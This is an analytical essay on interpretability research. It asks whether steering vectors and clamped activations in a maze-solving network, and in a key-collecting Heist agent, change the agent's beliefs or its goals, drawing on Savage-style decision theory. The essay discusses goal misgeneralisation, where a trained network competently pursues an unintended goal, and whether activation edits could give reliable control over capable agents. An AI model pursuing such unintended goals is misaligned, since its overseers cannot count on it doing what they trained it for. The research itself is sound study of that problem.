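Baccelli's main example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987). Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and we want to learn from his bets how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Suppose he thinks the chances are even, but would enjoy money half as much if she died. A bet on success is then worth twice as much to him as the same bet on failure, and Savage's method assigns success a probability of 2/3. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he will never bet on failure, and the method assigns failure probability zero.

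To use a side bet on the cheese, we therefore have to assume that the cheese's location doesn't affect the value of the sugar water. A slightly weaker assumption is enough for studying steering, because the experimenter can offer the same bet with and without the vector. Sugar water may be worth more to the agent when the cheese is on the left than when it isn't, as long as the vector doesn't change the ratio of the two values. In the example above, the vector changed this ratio from 1 to 4, which has the same effect on the bet as changing the odds that the cheese is on the left from 1:1 to 4:1.

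Savage thought the assumption was safe in some cases, although he couldn't say formally why. Most people value a car the same whatever number comes up in a lottery, apart from the effect of any winnings. If an agent learned in mazes where the cheese was placed at random, it would be strange for it to value sugar water four times as much when the cheese was on the left. Smaller effects are easier to believe. Cheese makes animals thirsty, so an agent that expects to eat it may value a drink more in the state where the bet pays out.

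Savage's example of a bet avoids this problem. A man is about to break two eggs, one brown and one white, and we offer him a dollar if he names one that turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so only the dollar depends on his guess or on the state of the eggs. For our agent, we would likewise replace the prizes in the maze with a fixed meal before offering the side bet.

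Another check is to vary the size of the prize. Savage's postulate P4 requires that the event a person prefers to bet on doesn't depend on the prize. Karni and Schmeidler describe someone who values money at its face value if alive but at its square root if dead. For a prize of $100, this person prefers a bet on an event with a probability of 1/20 in which they live (100/20 = 5) to a bet on an event with a probability of 1/3 in which they die (10/3, or about 3.3). For $25 the preference reverses, with 1.25 against about 1.7. An experimenter who tried both prizes would notice that something other than probability was involved. But the check can't detect our agent with the multipliers, or the Mr Smith who enjoys money half as much, because when all the utilities in a state are multiplied by the same number, changing the prize never reverses the preference between bets.

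The agent must also have no influence over the event. Baccelli mentions an archer who is offered money if he misses the target. He may take the bet because he intends to miss, and an agent that could move the cheese might likewise bet on an outcome it intends to bring about.

An experimenter can fix the odds as one way to separate belief from utility. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds preferences that a person would have under hypothetical probabilities, and *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds preferences over lotteries whose prizes each combine a state and an outcome. For our agent, the experimenter could toss a fair coin in front of it to decide where the cheese goes. If the vector had only raised p, the coin should bring p back to 0.5, and the agent would refuse the side bet because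 it would value the bet at 2 and refusing at 2.5. The agent with the multipliers would still accept, because it would value the bet at 3.2.

Baccelli points out that it is doubtful what such preferences mean in practice for people, since nobody can let Mr Smith choose the odds of his wife's survival. This is less of a problem for artificial agents, because someone who builds mazes can set the odds. The more serious risk is that a vector added at every step will hold p at 0.8 whatever the coin shows, and then both agents will accept.

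These limits apply to what we can infer from choices. The paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* treats some representations as psychologically different even though they determine the same preferences. The two agents here store different numbers, and someone who could read their programs would see which number the vector had changed. But a simple network may not store belief and desire separately. If it only ever has to choose at this fork, it could store just the score of 8 for the left arm, leaving no separate belief for a side bet to reveal.

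### When one vector changes two variables

So far each vector has changed one thing. Suppose a vector changes two, raising p to 0.6 and v to 11. The left arm scores 0.6 × 11 = 6.6, so the agent goes left. It refuses the side bet, which is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, because that is less than 2.5, and it takes the rival prize because 11 is less than 12. An experimenter might rule out belief and desire on these results and conclude that the vector promotes turning left, although b is still 0. If the vector had instead raised p to 0.64 and v to 12.5, the agent would have accepted the side bet, since 2.56 is more than 2.5, and taken the cheese over the rival prize, since 12.5 is more than 12.

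Varying each alternative until the agent changes its choice is better in such cases than relying on yes-or-no answers, which are too crude. If p is 0.6 and v is 11, the agent starts accepting the side bet when the sure amount falls below 2.4, so p = 2.4/4 = 0.6. It starts taking the cheese when the rival falls below 11, so v = 11. It returns to the right arm when the seeds are worth more than 6.6, which equals p × v, so b is 0. If it returned only when they were worth more than 9.6, b would be 3. The estimate of p still depends on the sugar water having the same value wherever the cheese is.

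Even correct figures for p and v don't show that the vector acts on both. Perhaps the smell of cheese makes the agent hungrier, so that its appetite grows with its confidence that there is cheese in the left arm:

v = 5 + 10p

When p is 0.5 this gives the original value of 10, and when p is 0.6 it gives 11. A vector that carried only information about the cheese would then change the desire too, and every choice above would come out the same. To test for this, we could clamp p at 0.5 inside the agent while adding the vector, then repeat the choice between the cheese and the rival. If the agent now gives up the cheese for anything worth more than 10, the desire changed because the belief did. If the rival still has to be worth more than 11, the vector acts on the desire directly.

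## A maze-solving network: removing the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues described the cheese vector in a blog post in March 2023. At the end of that month, Turner's *Maze-solving agents* described a second vector, which draws the mouse to the top-right corner of the maze. The team's paper followed in October. Readers of both posts soon suggested that the vectors might change what the mouse perceives without changing its goal.

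### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues used a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a network still acts competently in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The network has 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Langosco's group trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares and rewarded it whenever the mouse reached the cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

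When Mini and colleagues put the cheese in other places, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right. In some mazes it reached neither. To find out what the choice depends on, they collected 5,239 mazes that have a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner part. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct route to each. The researchers then tried to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese from three features of the maze:

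- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

These predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese as any of the three distances grew, and the distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour to get cheese near the corner, but in another, where the cheese is further from the corner, it doesn't make a two-square detour.

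Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They also think that seeing cheese close by activates the goal of getting it, because the cheese's straight-line distance from the decision square has an effect even after they control for the number of steps. If the mouse were only seeking the quickest route to its reward, only the number of steps would matter. This effect is the least secure of the three. When the team repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the effect had the expected sign in nine, vanished in three and reversed in one.

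We also can't tell from the statistics whether the mouse wants distant cheese less or just registers it less strongly. The network trained only with cheese in one region, so poor recognition of cheese outside it would explain the corner's influence. But convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole picture, so they should recognise cheese about equally well everywhere.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

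Write A(m, c, a) for the activations about halfway through the network when the maze is m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at a. The cheese vector for that maze is

v = A(m, c, start) − A(m, ∅, start)

where ∅ means that there is no cheese and "start" is the mouse's starting square, in the bottom-left corner. The activations at this layer form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, and each grid is a kind of coarse map of the picture.

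Mini and colleagues tested the cheese vector in 100 mazes, recording how likely the mouse was to step towards the cheese at the decision square. Subtracting the vector cut the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went to the top right instead. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. Changing the vector's strength made no appreciable difference.

To check that they weren't simply disrupting the network, the researchers added random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector. This made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, whereas subtracting the cheese vector left it able to find its way. Turner repeated the subtraction on the other 14 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, with cheese regions from 1×1 to 15×15, and it reduced cheese-seeking in nearly all of them. The result for the 2×2 network was unclear because it rarely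 went for the cheese to begin with, and the 1×1 network never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to reduce.

The vector is much less general across cheese positions. A vector from one maze worked in another with different walls but cheese in the same position. It usually failed when the cheese was elsewhere, and the researchers roughly estimate that the cheese has to be within about two squares of its original position. Two squares of a 25×25 maze are a little more than one cell of the 16×16 grid, so this is close to the finest detail one would expect such a map to show.

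If the vector carried a general motivation to get cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and adding it should make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested instead that it affects the network's ability to detect cheese at one place. Subtracting it would then signal that there is no cheese there. Adding it would signal cheese where the network already detects it, so nothing would change. In the constructed agent from the previous section, this would be like raising p when p is already 1.

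If subtracting the vector stops the network seeing the cheese, the mouse should behave just as it does when the cheese isn't there. It does in two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, but not in a few others, so the original post denied that the mouse acts as if it can't see the cheese. An appendix to the paper is more favourable to the idea. It concludes that subtracting the vector "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location", and calls this an important approximation that is not the whole story. The comparison covers only a handful of mazes, so it is hard to tell how good the approximation is.

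Even a perfect match would not prove that v is purely perceptual. Hiding the cheese stops the network from detecting it and also stops anything that detection would have triggered. If some of those later effects were already present halfway through the network, the contrast pair would have captured them too. The failure to transfer does count against a general drive toward cheese, since such a drive would not depend on where the cheese was. It doesn't distinguish "there is cheese here" from "go here", because both depend on the cheese's location.

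### Erasing the cheese from the picture

One reader of Mini and colleagues' post was fairly sure that subtracting the cheese vector stops the network from detecting the cheese. If we did the subtraction on the image's pixels, the difference between the pictures with and without cheese would be the cheese itself, so subtracting it would erase the cheese and the mouse would ignore it. The reader expected the same to happen in later layers while the network was still mainly working out what was in the picture. By this reasoning, if the subtraction stopped working at some layer, that would be where the network had started to plan the mouse's moves.

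The post already contained a reply to the charge that the result is trivial. The researchers computed the vector at the starting square but applied it everywhere, so the cheese need not cancel out exactly.

That is true, but the subtraction may still do nothing more than erase the cheese. In the toy network with two activations, subtracting the vector after the mouse had moved gave (1, 4). If the same maze without cheese, with the mouse on that same square, also gives (1, 4), then the subtraction has erased the cheese exactly, even though the vector came from a different square. If the maze without cheese gives (0, 4) instead, the subtraction has left the first activation 1 too high.

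More generally, suppose the activations are a sum of separate contributions from the maze, the cheese and the mouse:

A(m, c, a) = M(m) + C(c) + P(a)

If we take the contribution of missing cheese to be zero, the cheese vector is C(c) wherever the mouse stands, and subtracting it always gives the activations for the empty maze. This holds for the pixels as long as the mouse and the cheese don't overlap. The starting square matters only if some activations depend on the mouse and the cheese jointly. Each activation in a convolutional layer depends on only part of the picture, which limits how many can depend on both. The mazes where subtracting the vector differs from hiding the cheese may be ones where this joint dependence is strong, in which case the difference wouldn't be evidence about motivation.

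The team tried the subtraction at every available layer and chose the one where the results looked interesting. Turner later recalled that the cheese vector didn't really work at the others, though he hadn't checked recently. That seems implausible for the very first layer, where the subtraction does almost the same thing as erasing pixels. If the vector does fail in later layers, the reader would explain this by saying that planning has begun there. But it might also fail because later activations depend more on the cheese and the mouse jointly, so a vector computed with the mouse at the starting square no longer fits once the mouse moves.

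### Adding the top-right vector

Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was drawn more strongly to the top right when the maze let it get closer to the corner. Turner used this to make a new contrast pair. One picture shows an ordinary maze, and the other shows the same maze with a corridor opened to the top-right corner. The mouse is at the start in both pictures, and the cheese is in the same place. The top-right vector is the difference between the network's activations on the two pictures.

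The paper contradicts itself about which set of activations to subtract. In the formula in its main text, Mini and colleagues take the original maze and subtract the open one, from which they have also removed the cheese. The caption to their picture of the two mazes has the open maze minus the original. The caption is probably right, because adding the vector at the starting square then gives exactly the activations for the open maze:

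A(original) + [A(open) − A(original)] = A(open)

This fits Grietzer's observation that the mouse goes to the corner more when the path there is open. With the order in the formula, adding the vector would move the activations away from those for an open maze, so it would be surprising if this attracted the mouse to the corner. The formula also conflicts with Turner's account, in which the cheese is the same in both pictures.

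In the same 100 mazes, adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to choose the path to the top right at the decision square. In one maze, the mouse normally turns down the right-hand column and settles well below the corner, but with the vector it goes up. In that maze, adding half the vector had only a slight effect, and adding five times the vector had little more effect than adding it once. With twenty times the vector, the mouse tended to go down or left. The vector usually had a weaker effect in small mazes. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

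Subtracting the top-right vector, however, did not make the mouse less likely to go to the top right, and Turner wrote that he did not know why.

### An open path or a stronger pull

The paper suggests that the network keeps track of the "priority" of going to the top-right corner, and that the vector raises this priority. That would be a version of the desire reading. A reader of Turner's post proposed a world-model reading instead. Suppose the mouse values a square by

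x + y + 10 × [found cheese]

where x and y say how far right and how far up the square is, and the last term is 10 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The two pictures in the contrast pair differ in whether there is a path to the corner, so the obvious effect of adding the vector is to make the mouse think that there is one. It then heads for the corner because it expects to get further up and to the right, although its values are the same as before.

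This formula shows where the two readings differ. Let x and y run from 0 to 24, and suppose the best square the mouse can reach in the top right is a dead end at (24, 14), which is worth 38. In one maze the cheese is at (13, 17), so getting it is worth 13 + 17 + 10 = 40. In another it is at (10, 16), worth 36. On the world-model reading, adding the vector makes the corner at (24, 24), worth 48, seem reachable. For the priority reading, suppose that adding the vector doubles the weight on x + y and subtracting it halves the weight. Each entry in the table gives the value of the cheese, the value of the top right, and the mouse's choice.

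| Change | Cheese at (13, 17) | Cheese at (10, 16) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 to 38, cheese | 36 to 38, top right |
| Add an apparent path | 40 to 48, top right | 36 to 48, top right |
| Double the priority | 70 to 76, top right | 62 to 76, top right |
| Subtract a path that isn't there | 40 to 38, cheese | 36 to 38, top right |
| Halve the priority | 25 to 19, cheese | 23 to 19, cheese |

Adding the vector leads to the same choices whether it encodes the priority of reaching the corner or a path to it. Subtracting it distinguishes the two readings, but only in the maze where the mouse was already ignoring the cheese. If the vector encodes priority, subtracting it should send the mouse back to the cheese. If it encodes a path, subtracting it should change nothing, because there was no path to the corner to remove. In the experiment, subtracting the vector changed nothing, which is consistent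 with the path reading.

Another reader argued that even if the network detects a path, it presumably uses this to work out something like an attraction to the top right. Subtracting that attraction should then have an effect whether or not there is a path. Subtraction had no effect, which suggests that the edited layer contains something closer to the path than to the attraction. The reader suggested repeating the experiment at a later layer, where subtraction might begin to work.

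Both asymmetries could arise because the network contains many units that replace negative numbers with zero. If the input to such a unit is −1, adding 3 raises its output from 0 to 2, but subtracting 3 leaves it at 0. The next block of layers after the edit begins with such units, although a second route carries the numbers past them unchanged. A vector could therefore work in only one direction, whatever it represented.

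A defender of the priority reading could use this to argue that priority is already at its minimum. But the mouse often heads for the top right without steering, so its overall priority isn't at the minimum in those mazes. The defender would have to say that the vector affects only an extra attraction, which is absent until a path to the corner opens up. That attraction would appear exactly when the path did, so subtracting the vector in ordinary mazes could not distinguish the attraction from the path.

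Adding the cheese vector generally did not make the mouse seek cheese more. If the vector encodes a desire for cheese, adding it should have had an effect, because the mouse ignores the cheese in many mazes and so could want it more. If the vector encodes the perception of cheese, adding it may have done little because the mouse already saw the cheese as clearly as it could. However, Turner found that adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze in the network trained on the 6×6 region. That network's cheese signal may have been weaker to begin with, so strengthening it made a difference, but a stronger desire would explain the result equally well.

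Moving the top-right vector between mazes gives a better clue. A vector from one maze often works in another with different walls. This puzzled Turner, who would have expected a desire to go to the top right to be mixed with information about the walls. One reader thought it made sense if the vector helps the network choose between ways of deciding where to go, which is close to the priority reading. But a signal for an opening at the top right of the picture would also transfer between mazes whose corners are in the same part of the picture.

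The two explanations lead to different predictions when the mazes differ in size. Turner took the vector from a 3×3 maze and added it in a much larger one, where the mouse navigated competently to the middle. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, surrounded by walls, so the top right of a 3×3 maze is near the picture's centre. If the vector had raised the priority of reaching the top-right corner, the mouse should have gone to the corner of the larger maze. A signal for an opening at a particular place in the picture better explains why it went to the middle. However, this is only one pair of mazes, and a vector that set that place as the mouse's destination would have had the same effect.

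Turner uses an imaginary experiment on people to explain what he hopes such vectors could do. Experimenters record a person's brain activity while the person watches television and smells a doughnut, subtract the activity recorded while the person watches television without the smell, and add the difference to the person's brain activity at work. The person now wants to eat doughnuts. This example fits the perceptual reading at least as well as Turner's own, because the two situations differ in a smell, and smelling a doughnut that isn't there could easily make someone want one. Turner says in a footnote that the analogy may fail if the top-right vector doesn't make the network want the corner more. He uses "wants X" to mean that, in the right context, something influences the network to steer towards X. By that definition, a mouse that heads for the corner because it sees a path that isn't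 there also wants the corner more.

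## The same network: moving one activation, and the dispute over belief or motivation

Subtracting the cheese vector changes many activations at once, so it doesn't show which of them matter. The edited layer has 128 grids, which Mini and colleagues call channels. Grietzer went through the channels that the vector affects. In channel 55 he found positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese in the picture, the positive numbers moved with it. They found eleven channels that follow the cheese this way, judging by eye.

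Grietzer then set channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but consistently less inclined to seek the cheese, and he noticed no other change. Turner suspected that moving the channel's positive values would change where the mouse went.

### Clamping one activation

To test this, the researchers fixed one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, at +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The grid is a coarse map of the maze, so each activation in it corresponds to a place. The mouse often went to the place they had chosen and ignored the real cheese.

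To measure the effect, they took the shortest path from the mouse's starting square to a target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the n steps along it:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root makes paths of different lengths comparable. If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to each of three steps and 0.2 to a fourth, the result is about 0.62. The researchers removed the cheese from their mazes and targeted every square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they clamped channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they clamped one activation in each of the eleven channels at +1.0. These figures are per step, so a mouse with a 0.647 chance of taking each step correctly would complete a 20-step path without a mistake or a pause about once in 6,000 attempts. At 0.695, it would do so about once in 1,400. A mouse that hesitates can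 still reach the target.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either kind of clamping, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

Clamping also works better in some places than in others. In a comment on the post by Mini and colleagues, Turner estimated off the cuff that changing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes half the time, but to the bottom right only about 14% of the time. In general, it is harder to send the mouse to squares further from the path to the top-right corner. Similarly, the mouse often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner. This similarity is what one would expect if clamping makes the network register cheese that isn't there, but it is only weak evidence, because the pull of the corner would also compete with a newly added desire to go somewhere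 else.

The size of the clamped value is a problem for any interpretation. Channel 55 is normally about 0.6 at the cheese, so +5.5 is roughly nine times its usual value. The team chose that number by hand after trying different values on one maze. A defender of the desire reading could point out that cheese can be nine times as attractive but not nine times as present in one place. But a larger number might also represent stronger evidence of cheese, and a single channel may need a large value to outweigh ten others that don't indicate any cheese there.

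### Activations from another maze

Resampling avoids this problem because it uses only values that the network itself produces. The researchers ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of the eleven channels, and put them into the network while it processed the first maze. They left the other 117 channels unchanged. If the eleven channels' effect on behaviour depends only on the cheese's location, the copied values should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the locations differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

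Mini and colleagues tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for values from a maze with cheese in the same place. In one example, the mouse goes to the apparent location of the cheese when it is near the top right and ignores it when it is far away, much as it does with real cheese.

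An appendix to the paper reports a weaker result. For 30 mazes, the researchers calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities on average across all open squares. They also did this for eleven channels picked at random from the rest.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

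As the team expected, the cheese's location matters for the first group and not for the second. But if the first group carried only location, the 0.88% figure should be close to zero, and it is 70% of the figure for cheese in a random place and higher than both figures for the random channels.

The team's explanation is that they had probably selected channels that influence the mouse unusually strongly, so disturbing them has a more noticeable effect. They also note that the average doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. That is a good reason to give more weight to the results at decision squares, because the mouse has little to decide at most others. Even at decision squares, however, the 11% shows that the channels carry something besides the location of the cheese.

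The activations around the cheese could carry information about nearby walls, or something like how attractive the cheese is in that particular maze. Resampling can't distinguish these possibilities, but the second is limited because each activation at this layer depends on only part of the image. In a large maze, the activations around the cheese can't depend on a mouse that is far away, so they can't record whether the mouse will pursue the cheese from where it is.

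### Belief or motivation

In their post, Mini and colleagues called channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivations". They also wrote that the eleven channels affect later circuits "basically by passing messages about where the cheese is". A reader asked in the comments why they didn't simply say that channel 55 encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that the agent's model of where the cheese is should obviously change when the cheese moves, so the belief description seemed at least as likely as the motivational one.

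Grietzer replied that several channels encode the cheese's location and seem to start different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He suggested thinking of each channel as a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations.

Turner added that he would count changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as part of changing its motivation. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean, roughly, the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to some region of the maze, which depends on the cheese's location if there is any cheese. He wrote that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that aren't motivational in themselves. He expected this to feel strange at first, and to make people wonder where the motivation is if the channel only represents the cheese's position.

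The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler things and that changing a belief can redirect behaviour, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, changing its model of the world won't reliably produce a general kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Some other part of the agent might allow such control, and the reader would call that part its values. A utility function is the standard example, though the reader accepted that trained agents might not have one.

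Turner agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't give that kind of control. He didn't think it practical to control a highly capable system by redirecting its internal search either. He was more interested in how training produces motivational circuitry and what this implies about how to train systems.

Grietzer's reply has some experimental support. Clamping channel 88 has much the same effect as clamping channel 55, but clamping channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Another analysis by the team suggested that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. But different uses don't turn a record into a motive, just as a weather forecast is still a forecast when a farmer and an airline act on it in different circumstances and for different purposes. Grietzer's phrase "perceptual gate" fits the reader's view quite well, since it places perception in the channel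 and pursuit in whatever comes after it.

His point is stronger if each channel has only one use. If the network uses channel 42 only to make the mouse approach cheese, the channel is a good candidate for what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, which describes the world and directs action at once. The experiments don't show whether the channels have other uses, and it isn't obvious what those would be in a network rewarded only for reaching cheese.

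Turner is right that we should expect any motivational ingredient in the network to be made of ordinary arithmetic, but parts made of ordinary arithmetic can still have different jobs. A thermostat set to 20 degrees will warm the room to 23 if we turn the dial up to 23, or if we bend the thermometer so that it reads three degrees too low. Both are simple physical changes to the same control loop, but an engineer can tell them apart by their other effects. If the thermometer also controls a frost alarm that should sound at 5 degrees, bending it will make the alarm sound at 8, while turning the dial won't affect the alarm.

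Turner's definition covers both the dial and the thermometer, because both are part of the loop that brings the room to its target temperature. It would also cover the buzzsaw detector that Hilton and colleagues removed from their game-playing agent, since that was part of the circuitry for avoiding buzzsaws. By this definition, clamping channel 55 changes part of the mouse's motivation, but that doesn't answer the reader's question of which part.

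*High-level interpretability* (2023), a study of the same family of networks, uses a similarly broad definition. It defines an agent's objective as the criterion by which the agent selects actions that lead to its target, and counts the target's current location as part of this criterion. The study trained probes to find the locations of objects from the network's activations. In a cheese-seeking network, the locations of the cheese and the mouse remained easy to read in the middle and later layers. The location of a red gem, which was irrelevant to the task, was about as hard to read as in an untrained network. This gives some support to Turner's approach, because the locations that a network represents are a clue to its goals. But the study notes that its method can't distinguish an objective of going to the cheese from one of avoiding it, or an objective from other information that the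 agent uses to choose actions.

Part of the disagreement is about how finely to describe a goal. When a commuter learns that her train leaves from platform 9 instead of platform 4, her immediate goal changes from reaching platform 4 to reaching platform 9, but she still has the goal of catching her train. Similarly, Turner can correctly say that clamping channel 55 gives the mouse a new target, even though the reader is also right that the mouse is still after cheese. But a new target of this kind follows from a new belief, so it gives no reason to think the channel stores a desire.

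The reader's argument is mainly about whether edits are useful for control, and an edit that is useless for controlling a capable planner could still change its goals. But the argument does suggest a way to test whether an edit changes a belief or a goal. If we make a tidying robot believe that there is a red ball on a high shelf, it might fetch a ladder, ask someone tall for help or leave that ball until last. To make it stroke cats by changing its beliefs, we would have to make it falsely believe that stroking cats helps to tidy up balls. If we changed what it wants instead, it should stroke cats in many different situations and work out for itself how to reach each cat. We can't run this test on the maze network, because its only response to cheese is to go towards it or not.

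### Where the attraction might be

If channel 55 only records where the cheese is, the attraction to cheese must come from somewhere else. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Several channels there seem to promote movement in a particular direction. When the total activity in channel 121 is high, for example, the mouse nearly always goes up. In mazes like those used in training, this almost always takes it towards the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up in about 95% of cases, but this often leads it to the top-right corner.

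The same study then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is usually a mistake. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the change. This fits the action reading, in which the channel promotes going up even when that takes the mouse away from the cheese.

So the middle of the network has signals for where the cheese is, and the layers near the end have signals for which way to go. Nobody has found a separate activation between them for wanting cheese, and there may not be one. The attraction could lie in the weights, the fixed numbers that the later layers use to turn location signals into direction signals. If so, no experiment that edits activations would find it as a distinct signal.

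### Retraining the later layers

An experiment could test this possibility by changing the later weights, leaving channel 55 unchanged, and checking whether clamping the channel then has the opposite effect. No published study of the maze network appears to have done this.

1. Freeze the first half of the network, up to and including the layer with channel 55. The same picture will then produce the same numbers there as before.
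2. Build mazes with a single fork and put cheese at the end of one branch, chosen at random. Retrain the later layers with a reward for reaching the end of the other branch and a penalty for reaching the cheese.
3. Check on new mazes that the mouse avoids real cheese wherever it is.
4. Remove the cheese, clamp channel 55 at a place in one branch, and compare the mouse's choice with its choice when nothing is clamped.

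Rewarding the mouse for reaching a new object, such as a gem, may not work, though it seems simpler. The probes in *High-level interpretability* suggest that the first half of the network may already have discarded most of the information about where a gem is, and the later layers can't recover information the frozen layers have lost.

Suppose the retrained mouse takes the left branch half the time when there is no cheese, and only 10% of the time when there is cheese on the left. If channel 55 carries information about location, clamping it on the left should lower the figure from 50% towards 10%, because the mouse will avoid the cheese it seems to detect. If the channel carries an attraction that survives the retraining, the figure should rise above 50%. Clamping an unrelated channel should leave it near 50%. The experiment should use a clamped value close to 0.6, because the later layers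 might respond unpredictably to a value nine times as large as any in training.

Old goals can outlast retraining, which could mislead the experimenter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in small mazes, then retrained most of them to reach a different object. When given a choice between pairs of objects, the agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second did not share. A retrained mouse might therefore approach the clamped location because its later layers had kept some of their old attraction to cheese, not because channel 55 contained any. The third step is meant to catch this, if the experimenter checks how the mouse responds to real cheese at the same places. The risk may also be smaller here, since the mouse would be penalised for approaching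 the cheese, whereas Brown and Young gave their agents no reason to avoid the first object.

The simple version of the experiment has a more serious problem. Retraining makes the later layers respond to whatever reliably accompanies the cheese. If channel 55 did carry an attraction, it would still be positive wherever there was cheese, and the later layers could learn to move away from it. The mouse would then avoid the clamped location whether the channel carried a belief or an attraction. Approach would be a striking result, but avoidance seems much more likely, and it would show only that nothing in the channel itself determines which way the mouse goes.

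A better version would keep channel 55 out of the retraining. During the second step, the experimenter would fill the channel with values from mazes without cheese, so the later layers would have to learn to avoid cheese using the other ten channels and anything else in the network that tracks it. The experimenter would then restore channel 55 and clamp it. The later layers would have had no chance to learn a new response to this channel, so if the mouse avoided the clamped location, the best explanation would be that channel 55 contributes to a shared record of where the cheese is, and that the new aversion uses this record as the old attraction did.

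If the mouse approached instead, channel 55 would still produce approach through its own route, much as Grietzer's reply suggests. This result would be harder to interpret, because retraining might have reversed the network's response to each of the other channels separately and left its response to channel 55 unchanged, even if all eleven carried only location.

The closest thing to this experiment in a language model is in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained further in step-by-step reasoning. The retrained model often backtracks, breaking off a line of thought, typically with the word "wait", and trying another. The researchers computed a steering vector from the original model's activations on the text just before such moments. Adding this vector to the retrained model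 made it backtrack more, but adding it to the original model did not.

Someone who had seen only the retrained model might have taken this vector to represent an urge to backtrack. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents a more abstract concept that is present in both models and that the retrained one has learned to use differently. They also found that the vector doesn't directly raise the probability of words like "wait", so it isn't merely promoting an output. The parallel with the proposed experiment is loose, because nobody froze the early layers while the model was learning to reason, and the training gave the vector a new effect without reversing an old one.

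An experiment on mice did produce a reversal. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram* (2014), researchers labelled brain cells that were active during a frightening or rewarding experience, so that they could reactivate them with light. The cells were either in the hippocampus, which represents places and contexts among other things, or in the amygdala, which helps to determine whether something is good or bad for the animal. The researchers then reactivated the cells while giving the mouse an experience of the opposite kind. According to RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, this switched the effect of the hippocampal cells from bad to good or from good to bad, and the researchers attributed the switch to changes in the connections between those cells and the amygdala.

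*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a later review, explains that as an animal learns, the same hippocampal representation of a context can become linked to different circuits for good and bad outcomes. But certain cells in the amygdala respond specifically to good or to bad outcomes, and learning can't readily attach them to the opposite kind. When the later layers are retrained, channel 55 should behave like the hippocampal cells if it carries information about location, and more like the amygdala cells if it carries a fixed attraction.

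## A key-collecting agent: does steering use the network's own mechanism?

The maze-solving mouse only ever headed for cheese or a corner, so it is hard to tell a change in its goal from a change in its representation of where things are. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in the post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied an agent with four things to collect. In the game, Heist, the agent has to reach a gem behind up to three locks, each of which opens only with the key of the same colour. The keys come in a fixed order, so in a level with all three locks the agent has to collect the blue key, then the green, then the red, before the gem.

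The network is small, with five convolutional layers, and its design follows that of the one in which Hilton and colleagues found the buzzsaw feature. The researchers trained it for about 800 million steps on newly generated levels, until it mastered the game.

### One number added everywhere

The researchers built a cross-shaped maze, with no locks and one item in each arm, to see what the agent does when nothing forces the order. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time, keeping to its training order even though that order was no longer useful.

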